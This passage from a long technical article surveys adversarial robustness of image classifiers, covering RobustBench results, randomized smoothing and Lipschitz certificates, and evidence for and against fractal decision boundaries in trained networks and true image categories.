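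Most test images in the third row withstand attacks of L2 size 0.5, which were enough to change every label when Paiton and colleagues tested an ordinary network.

These figures are upper limits, because a better attack could lower them. With MeanSparse, the 94-layer network scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would be the highest CIFAR-10 result at 8/255, but RobustBench lists it at 73.10% after an attack adapted to MeanSparse. The MeanSparse figures in the table come from AutoAttack alone, so they may also be a little high.

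*Rethinking RobustBench* (2025) also notes that many leading networks train on millions of synthetic images, some of which closely resemble test images. Training on only the 1% most similar to test images could give robustness comparable to training on the full set. The RobustBench leaderboard may therefore overstate how well these networks would withstand attacks on truly new images.

Progress in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has slowed. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) reports a rise from 44% to 71% in about six years, or roughly 4.5 percentage points a year. Bartoldson and colleagues added less than three points in 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists their network first. Bunzel notes that the newest network on RobustBench dates from 2024, so the standstill may partly reflect a lack of new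 entries.

Robust accuracy on ImageNet rose sharply in 2024 but has barely improved since. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports 71.0%, 11.4 points above the previous record, for a network with about a billion parameters trained on about a billion images. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) report 71.54% under AutoAttack in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*.

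More computing power alone is unlikely to eliminate adversarial vulnerability. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to the results of networks of many sizes, and the curves for CIFAR-10 level off near 90% accuracy under attack. They estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as their best network used.

In a small test, people also scored only about 90% on the attacked images. About one image in ten no longer fitted its original label, so a network that changed its answer on one of those images might have been right. Part of the remaining gap therefore comes from the benchmark, which assumes that a change of eight brightness steps never alters the true class.

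Robustness also lowers accuracy on clean images. Bunzel compared adversarially trained networks with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. On average, the adversarially trained ones were less accurate by 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 8.5 points on ImageNet, and 17.5 points on CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

### Proof by majority vote

Randomized smoothing builds a new classifier from an existing one. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, lets the original network label each copy, and returns the most common label. Let p_A be the probability of the most common label and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no perturbation with an L2 size below

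R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can change the result of the vote. Here Φ⁻¹ is the same function as in the noise formula of Ford and colleagues.

For example, suppose σ is 0.5, the top class gets 99% of the votes and the runner-up gets 1%. Since Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.326 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.326,

R = 0.25 × 4.652 ≈ 1.16.

The proof is easiest to follow with two classes. Moving the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. Of all the ways to arrange the two classes so that the top class has probability p_A, one loses votes fastest: a flat boundary at right angles to δ. In that case, the top class's share falls to

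Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. This share stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Any other arrangement, however folded, keeps at least as many votes.

The theorem therefore holds for any boundary the original network has, whether fractal or even riddled. Since the flat boundary reaches the limit exactly, no method that uses only the vote shares can guarantee a larger radius.

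In practice, a computer has to estimate the shares from a finite number of noisy copies. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, use 10,000 copies and allow a 0.1% chance that a certificate is wrong. Even if every copy gets the same label, the result shows only that p_A is at least about 0.9993, which limits the radius to about 3.2σ. Certifying one CIFAR-10 image this way took 14 seconds on a single graphics card.

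### Why smoothing removes fractal detail

The smoothed classifier's score for class c is the probability that the original network f assigns a noisy copy to that class:

p_c(x) = ∫ over {t : f(t) = c} of (2πσ²)^(−N/2) · e^(−‖x − t‖²/(2σ²)) dt

The original decision boundary determines the region of integration, but the image x appears only in the Gaussian factor. That factor is analytic in x and decays fast enough that its integral over any region, even one with a fractal edge, is also analytic in x.

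The difference between two smoothed scores is therefore analytic too. Łojasiewicz's theorem, mentioned earlier, implies that its zeros have at most N − 1 dimensions unless the two scores are equal everywhere. That can happen only if the original classifier gives neither class any volume of input space. The smoothed boundary therefore has dimension N − 1, so its uncertainty exponent α is 1.

The noise level σ determines how fine a detail can survive smoothing. If the original labels alternate in stripes that repeat every σ, smoothing weakens the resulting variation in the scores by a factor of about 370 million. If the pattern repeats every 2σ, the factor is about 140.

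Smoothing the slope-5 map with σ = 0.1 reduces the infinitely many points of its fractal boundary to three, near 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. For the point 0.3, about 80% of the noisy copies go to plus infinity, which certifies a radius of about 0.085, although the nearest smoothed boundary point is about 0.2 away. Smoothing also changes some labels. The point 0.06 goes to plus infinity under the map, but most of its noisy copies go to minus infinity. If the narrow bands of the original pattern were correct, such changes would be errors.

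### Proof from a limit on steepness

Another kind of certificate uses the earlier bound r(x) ≥ m/L, where m is the top class's lead and L is a Lipschitz constant for the score differences. Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of an ordinary network's layers gives a valid L, but it is usually much too large to be useful. Ten layers that each stretch distances by at most a factor of two give a bound of 1,024, even if no input difference doubles in every layer.

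In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) avoid this problem by designing every layer so that it cannot increase distances. The weight matrices are orthogonal, so they rotate or reflect lists of numbers without changing the distance between any two lists. To combine information from different parts of an image, the network shifts some of its values to neighbouring positions, which also preserves distances. The activation function takes the absolute value of some numbers and leaves the rest unchanged.

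If a classifier's list of scores moves by at most 1 per unit of distance in the input, the difference between any two scores changes by at most √2 per unit. A lead of 0.6 over every other score therefore guarantees that the prediction stays the same within a radius of 0.6/√2, or about 0.42. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a certificate requires only one pass through the network and does not depend on random samples.

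A limit on steepness keeps fine folds away only from inputs with a large lead, whereas smoothing removes them everywhere. If the slope of the score difference is at most L, the difference can grow only a little between two closely spaced folds, so inputs there get small certificates.

### Certified accuracies and visible changes

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly with a proven radius of at least a given size. The Lipschitz results below are from Hu and colleagues. For the smoothing results, Sun and colleagues measured a method by Nicholas Carlini and co-authors that uses a diffusion model to remove most of the noise from each copy before classifying it.

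| Dataset | Method | Clean accuracy | L2 radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Lipschitz network | 92.7% | 0.14 | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Lipschitz network | 92.7% | 0.42 | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Smoothing, σ = 0.25 | 86.6% | 0.5 | 57.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Smoothing, σ = 0.5 | 73.5% | 1 | 28.6% |
| ImageNet | Lipschitz network | 57.0% | 0.14 | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | Lipschitz network | 41.0% | 1 | 22.4% |
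| ImageNet | Smoothing, σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 0.5 | 64.4% |
| ImageNet | Smoothing, σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 1 | 52.4% |

These results refute the strong form of the fractal claim, that no image can have a safe margin. For more than half of the CIFAR-10 test images, no perturbation with an L2 norm below 0.42 can change the Lipschitz network's correct label. Almost no image had a margin that large on the ordinary network that Paiton and colleagues tested.

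Certified accuracy is also improving. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images at a radius of 0.5 in 2019, compared with 64.4% in the table. At a radius of 1, Hu and colleagues' Lipschitz network reached 22.4%, up from 14.2% for the best earlier one in their comparison. Its accuracy kept rising as they enlarged it, up to two billion parameters.

A larger σ allows larger certified radii but lowers accuracy because it hides more of the image. Sun and colleagues use a second smoothed network to choose σ for each image. The second network must also certify that its choice stays the same nearby, so the final radius is the smaller of the two networks' certified radii. On ImageNet, this method certified 48.0% of images at a radius of 1 and 17.0% at a radius of 2. A fixed σ of 0.5 certified more at a radius of 1 but none at 2.

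The proven distances are small compared with many changes that people can see. An L2 change of 0.42 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image is about two brightness steps per value. A change of 1 spread evenly over an ImageNet photograph of 224 × 224 pixels is less than one step per value. Making a CIFAR-10 image brighter by 25 steps, about a tenth of the full range, is an L2 change of 5.4. People would easily recognise the brighter image, but it is far outside the certified radii in the table.

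However, the L2 size of a change doesn't closely match how visible it is. An attacker could use the same 0.42 to change a single colour value by 108 steps, which might leave a visible speck, and the certificate covers that change too.

At a radius of 0.42, the CIFAR-10 Lipschitz network certifies 55.8% of images and mislabels 7.3% even without a perturbation. It labels the other 36.9% correctly but can't guarantee that the label stays the same within that radius. For some of these images, a perturbation within the radius may change the label, while others may have larger margins than the proof can establish.

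### Does a changed boundary explain the original one?

Someone who favours the fractal explanation could reply that all these methods change the boundary, so large margins after special training don't explain why ordinary training leaves the boundary so close. This is a fair objection, especially to smoothing. Suppose a network mislabels 1% of the noisy copies of an image, and the errors lie in extremely thin cracks that reach almost to the image. The vote could still have a certified radius of 1.16, although the network's own margin would be almost zero. A certificate for the smoothed classifier therefore isn't evidence about the shape of the original boundary.

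The effect of noise might still reveal something about the shape of the error regions. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* argues that random noise protects well against errors in thin filaments, because it easily pushes an attacked image out, but poorly against errors in large solid regions. Adding noise raised a standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 1.3% to 49.6% under one L2 attack, but only from 0.2% to 12.0% under a different attack that took the noise into account. These results don't establish that the original errors lay in filaments, because the network also trained with noise, which could have moved its boundary. The paper describes its conclusions about the shape of the errors as qualitative and untested.

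The reply is weaker against explanations based on the layers or the images. Paiton and colleagues found that adversarial training enlarges the margins of networks with the same layers, so stacking layers doesn't by itself force the boundary close to every image. A network with 92.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 has certified margins of 0.42 for more than half of the images, so the borders between categories aren't too intricate for an accurate classifier to leave room around those images. The borders around the other images could still be intricate.

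The loss of clean accuracy may be a better clue to why ordinary training leaves the boundary so close. If fragile patterns help to identify photographs, as Ilyas and colleagues argue, ordinary training would lead a network to use them, and a network trained to resist attacks would have to stop using some of them. This would explain why robust networks are usually less accurate on clean photographs. But the loss could also come from the difficulty of the training problem or from limits on the network's design, so it isn't conclusive evidence for this explanation.

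## Whether the true categories could have fractal boundaries

Even if a trained network's boundary is smooth, the true boundary between the categories it is meant to learn could be fractal. Some real categories have fractal boundaries, but the known examples are defined by outcomes, such as whether a long process succeeds or fails. People usually sort photographs by how they look.

### The argument about business plans

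The LessWrong exchange about fractal categories began with an experiment that *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes. Justin Gilmer and co-authors created two classes of points, one on a sphere of radius 1 and the other on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. After training on a million points, a network made no errors on ten million new ones. But it had learned an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, that was wrong along most of its axes, so it still mislabelled some points on the spheres.

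One commenter doubted that real categories are this tidy. If business plans were scored from −1 to +1 on many measures, the commenter would not expect the profitable ones to fill a neat shell around an ideal plan, because a tiny change to a plan can slightly change what people do, which can completely change the outcome. If most categories are like this, there may be no smooth boundary for a robust classifier to find.

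Another participant replied that a boundary doesn't have to be smooth to exist or to be learnable. Some function relates business plans to their profitability. If a network approximates it well for normal plans but fails on specially constructed ones, the problem may be the network and its training, not the category.

The basins of Newton's method have a fractal boundary, yet a few lines of code can correctly label nearly every starting point with the root it reaches. A boundary can therefore be endlessly detailed and still follow from a short rule. But ordinary training may not find such a rule. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz proved that training is likely to fail on one family of finely folded patterns that a deep network could represent.

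The sphere experiment also shows that adversarial examples don't require the true categories to have a fractal boundary. A smooth sphere can separate the two classes, yet the network still made errors that random testing missed.

The commenter conceded that the fractal detail makes no difference at most points, but argued that it matters when an adversary chooses the point. Nobody in the exchange had measurements for business plans, and the commenter acknowledged that one can't rerun the world with slightly different plans.

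### Learning rates that work and learning rates that fail

Researchers can, however, rerun the training of a neural network, and the commenter cited a study that did this as an inspiration. *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal* (Sohl-Dickstein, 2024) examined which learning rates allow a network to train. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. If it is too high, the weights can grow without limit and training fails.

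The network had 16 inputs, 16 hidden tanh units and 272 weights, and it trained on 272 random examples. Sohl-Dickstein gave each of its two layers its own learning rate, so every pair of rates was a point in a plane. At each point, the network trained from the same starting weights for 500 steps, or sometimes 1,000. A run counted as successful if the average loss over its last 20 steps was below the starting loss.

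Sohl-Dickstein then zoomed in on the boundary between success and failure, doubling the magnification about 50 times. Each picture had 4,096 × 4,096 points. New detail kept appearing over more than ten orders of magnitude, until the zoom reached the limit of 64-bit precision and the pictures turned blocky.

The boundary was also fractal in five other setups:

- with ReLU units,
- with no activation function,
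- with small random batches of data,
- with a single training example,
- with a different pair of training settings.

*Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (2025), a follow-up study of transformers (the type of network behind most language models), lists measured dimensions from 1.17 to 1.98. In a plane, these correspond to uncertainty exponents α from 0.83 down to 0.02.

The shape of the loss helps to explain the fractal pattern. If the loss is a simple quadratic bowl, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from the minimum by a fixed number, so a single learning rate separates convergence from divergence. *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity* (2024) added a cosine ripple to simple losses. The boundary became fractal once the ripple was strong enough that the loss curved downwards in places.

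Parts of Sohl-Dickstein's boundary are not fractal, for a similar reason. When the first layer's learning rate is very small, effectively only the output layer trains. The problem then becomes linear regression, which has a bowl-shaped loss.

Even the fractal parts of the boundary must become smooth at a small enough scale, because with tanh units the loss after 500 steps is an analytic function of the two learning rates. Sohl-Dickstein's pictures suggest that this scale is too small for 64-bit numbers to resolve.

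The study also supports the commenter's point about chosen inputs. The best learning rates are usually close to the boundary, so anyone searching for the best settings tends to end up near the fractal region.

### Nearly identical starts with different outcomes

Ly and Gong (2025), in *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility*, kept the training settings fixed and varied the starting weights. They argue that the basins of attraction in weight space are riddled, meaning that every starting point that leads to one outcome has others arbitrarily close to it that lead to a different one.

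Their smallest model has two tanh units and four weights. It trains on eight random examples with a learning rate of 2.7. If the two units start with identical weights, they receive identical updates and stay identical. This symmetry provides the trapping region that riddling requires, and the model also meets the other conditions:

- The weights move chaotically within the trapping region.
- Nearby starts approach it on average, with the difference between the two units shrinking by about 1.9% per step.
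- The difference sometimes grows, as it did in 28.9% of 32-step stretches.
- Runs that escape can end with the two units' weights equal but opposite in sign, or with weights that grow to infinity.

Ly and Gong compared pairs of starting points at most ε apart in each weight. The share of pairs with different outcomes shrank in proportion to ε^0.080, so halving that share would require making ε nearly 6,000 times smaller.

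An exponent slightly above zero is compatible with riddling because Ly and Gong tested only one random neighbour per starting point. Under riddling, neighbours with other outcomes exist at every distance, but the chance of picking one can slowly fall to zero as the distance shrinks.

They also trained a 12-layer image network with 12,036 weights on MNIST, after deliberately mislabelling half of the training images. They defined each outcome as the set of units in the last hidden layer that shrank to almost nothing. A grid of 255 × 255 starting points led to 1,772 different outcomes.

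Around one starting point, the share of pairs with different outcomes hardly changed as ε fell by a factor of ten billion. The measured exponent was 0.000 ± 0.002. Even when the starts differed only in the last bit of their stored weights, 47.7% of pairs had different outcomes. Ly and Gong ruled out random computing errors by repeating the test on a processor that gives the same result every time.

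Networks with nearly identical starts also gave different labels to about 2.9% of inputs, and moving the starts closer together did not reduce this figure. Ly and Gong found similar patterns in other designs, including ResNets and the language model BERT, and in networks trained with correct labels. Lower learning rates made the outcomes reproducible but worsened training.

The evidence for riddling is strongest in the four-weight model, where the researchers could check each condition. They describe the results for the larger networks only as consistent with riddling. These networks trained for 30 passes through the data, and a finite number of training steps can approximate a riddled pattern only down to some cut-off scale.

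### Settings and weights are not images

The learning rates that work form a real category whose boundary looks fractal over a huge range of scales, so the commenter was right that such categories exist. But these studies examine learning rates and starting weights, not photographs. Once training ends, the weights are fixed, and a classifier with continuous scores cannot have riddled regions of images. Two trained networks that disagree on 2.9% of inputs have different boundaries, but both boundaries could be smooth.

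The intricate boundaries also come from hundreds or thousands of training steps, each of which starts from the result of the last. A business may work similarly, because each month's decisions depend on the previous month's results. By contrast, a person can name the animal in a photograph at a glance, so no comparable process amplifies a tiny difference between two photographs.

An image category could have a fractal boundary if its labels described a future outcome. Suppose each picture shows the starting angle and speed of the forced damped pendulum, and the label is the direction it will eventually rotate. The boundary between the labels would then be fractal, and people could not label the pictures by looking at them. CIFAR-10 labels instead describe what is visible in the picture.

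The commenter also proposed an experiment with Stable Diffusion, a program that generates images from text. The experimenter would blend the prompts "a horse", "a salad bowl" and "a mountain" in different proportions, use the same random starting noise each time, and chart which kind of image each blend produced.

In *Hessian Geometry of Latent Space in Generative Models*, Lobashev, Guskov and colleagues (2025) explored flat two-dimensional slices of the space of Stable Diffusion's starting points and used CLIP to measure how much the generated images differed. The images changed gradually within some regions. Between these regions, they found a fractal pattern of boundaries where the images changed abruptly and Stable Diffusion's Lipschitz constant appeared to grow without limit.

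Stable Diffusion also works by iteration, removing noise from an image over many steps. Its fractal boundaries lie in the space of starting points. Two almost identical starting points on opposite sides of a boundary can produce very different images, which are far apart in image space. The result therefore doesn't show that the boundary between horses and salad bowls is fractal in image space.

### What happens when a network learns fractal categories

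If the true categories of photographs were fractal, image networks should make the kinds of errors that networks make on known fractal basins. Shena, Kaloudis and colleagues (2021), in *On the approximation of basins of attraction using deep neural networks*, trained networks on the Lorenz system, a simplified model of a fluid heated from below whose state consists of three numbers. With the settings they used, the system settles at one of two fixed points, and the networks had to predict which one from the starting state.

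A parameter r, which represents the strength of the heating, controls how complicated the basins are. Fractal regions appear above r ≈ 13.9. Shena and colleagues report an accuracy of 97% at r = 12 and r = 16, but only 88% at r = 20. Accuracy also fell as basin entropy, which measures how thoroughly the outcomes are mixed, rose. A straight-line fit gives

accuracy ≈ 1.085 − 0.85 × basin entropy.

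In the fractal regions, the network gave both outcomes a probability of about 0.5. Outside these regions, it was confident and usually right. Shena and colleagues saw little benefit in using a more complex network.

Photographs don't seem to come from thoroughly mixed regions like those of the Lorenz system, where we would expect a network to have low confidence and make many errors on unaltered images. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network labels about 95% of unaltered images correctly, and adversarial attacks can make a network confidently wrong.

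The true categories could still contain fractal threads so thin that ordinary test images almost never fall in them. A network might then miss the threads and still assign labels with high confidence. But its errors would be the opposite of adversarial examples, because the true label would change inside a thread while the network's label stayed the same.

### How far apart the image classes are

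*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured how close images from different classes come to one another. The table gives L-infinity distances, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Restricted ImageNet uses only some of the ImageNet classes.

| Dataset | Closest test and training images from different classes | Closest training images from different classes | Typical attack size |
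|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |

The smallest gap between classes ranges from 3 to 36 times the usual attack size, excluding a few duplicates and very noisy images in SVHN and Restricted ImageNet. *OCCAM* (2024) also found gaps between the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet, using several distance measures to compare the features that trained networks extract from the images.

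Yang and colleagues prove that a robust classifier can exist when such gaps separate the classes. Suppose images from different classes are always at least 2r apart, and a classifier assigns each input to the class with the nearest member. If we move an image by less than r, it is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so the classifier gives it the same label. For the CIFAR-10 training images, r is 0.106, or about 27 brightness steps, compared with 8 for the usual attack.

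This classifier requires every possible member of each class, not just the training images. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that an image can be far from other classes and even farther from the other images in its own class. Assigning it to the class of its nearest neighbour would then give the wrong label, despite the gap between the classes.

The gaps may also be smaller than the samples suggest. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that with unlimited data, images from different classes might be close together. They argue that such pairs must be rare, because none appear in the test sets.

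In a space with thousands of dimensions, large gaps between samples are not strong evidence of a simple boundary. Suppose we create 50,000 random static images the size of CIFAR-10 images and label each by applying the slope-5 map to its average brightness. The true boundary is fractal, but the closest two images with different labels would typically be about 0.92 apart in L-infinity distance, because each pair has 3,072 chances to differ greatly in at least one value.

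The measurements by Yang and colleagues therefore don't rule out a fractal boundary somewhere between the classes. They show that, in these datasets, known images from other classes are not packed closely around each photograph. To find out whether the true boundary comes close to a photograph, we need to know how people would label altered versions of it.

### Images that people cannot tell apart

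Kamberov (2025), in *Doppelgängers and Adversarial Vulnerability*, studies "Doppelgängers", pairs of images that people cannot tell apart. Kamberov considers a classifier robust if it never gives the two images in a pair different labels. For some tasks, no such classifier exists.

This can happen because A may look the same as B, and B the same as C, while A and C look different. Suppose people can distinguish two brightness levels only if one is at least 2% higher than the other. A series of lights, each 1% brighter than the last, can then go from dim to bright with no visible difference between neighboring lights. Any classifier that labels some of these lights "dim" and others "bright" must change its label somewhere along the series, and the two lights on either side of that change look the same.

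Photographs can also form such a series. If people cannot see a change of one brightness step, a cat photograph can turn into a truck photograph in at most 255 invisible changes. A classifier that labels every possible image and calls the first photograph "cat" and the last "truck" must therefore give different labels to at least one pair of Doppelgängers.

Kamberov's argument implies that some errors of this kind are unavoidable, but it doesn't require a fractal boundary. In the brightness example, the boundary can be a single threshold. The label needs to change only once between the cat and the truck, so it can change where people are unsure, far from either clear photograph. The argument therefore doesn't explain why networks misclassify images almost identical to photographs that people classify easily.

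Kamberov also proves that a robust classifier exists if the images fall into at least as many groups as there are labels, with no series of Doppelgängers connecting one group to another. Kamberov defines closeness by what people can distinguish, and under that definition the classes of such a classifier have no boundaries, fractal or otherwise.

Suppose a photograph obviously shows a cat, and nobody can distinguish it from any image within a distance ε. Every one of those images then also shows a cat, so the true boundary is at least ε away, whatever its shape. If a network's label changes within that distance, the network has a decision boundary where the true categories have none.

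A single adversarial example is weaker evidence, because it tests only one altered image. People might give a different label to another image at the same distance from the original. An attack also searches for changes that fool the network, not changes that would alter what people see.

Guy Gaziv and co-authors looked for changes to images that alter what people see. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes how they attacked adversarially trained networks with perturbations of L2 size up to 30, using ImageNet pictures of 224 × 224 pixels. People who saw the altered pictures for up to 0.8 seconds often changed their answers too, whereas random changes of size 30 did not affect their answers. Typical ImageNet pictures are about 130 apart, so the human boundary is closer to some pictures than one might expect.

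Spread evenly, a change of size 30 shifts every value in the picture by about 20 brightness steps, while Goodfellow and colleagues needed only about one step per value to fool GoogLeNet. The experiment doesn't show how close the human boundary can get, because a better search might find smaller changes that work on people. In the test by Bartoldson and colleagues, one in ten attacked CIFAR-10 images no longer fitted its label, and the true boundary may be close to those images. In the rest, people still saw the original class, so a network that changed its label there was wrong.
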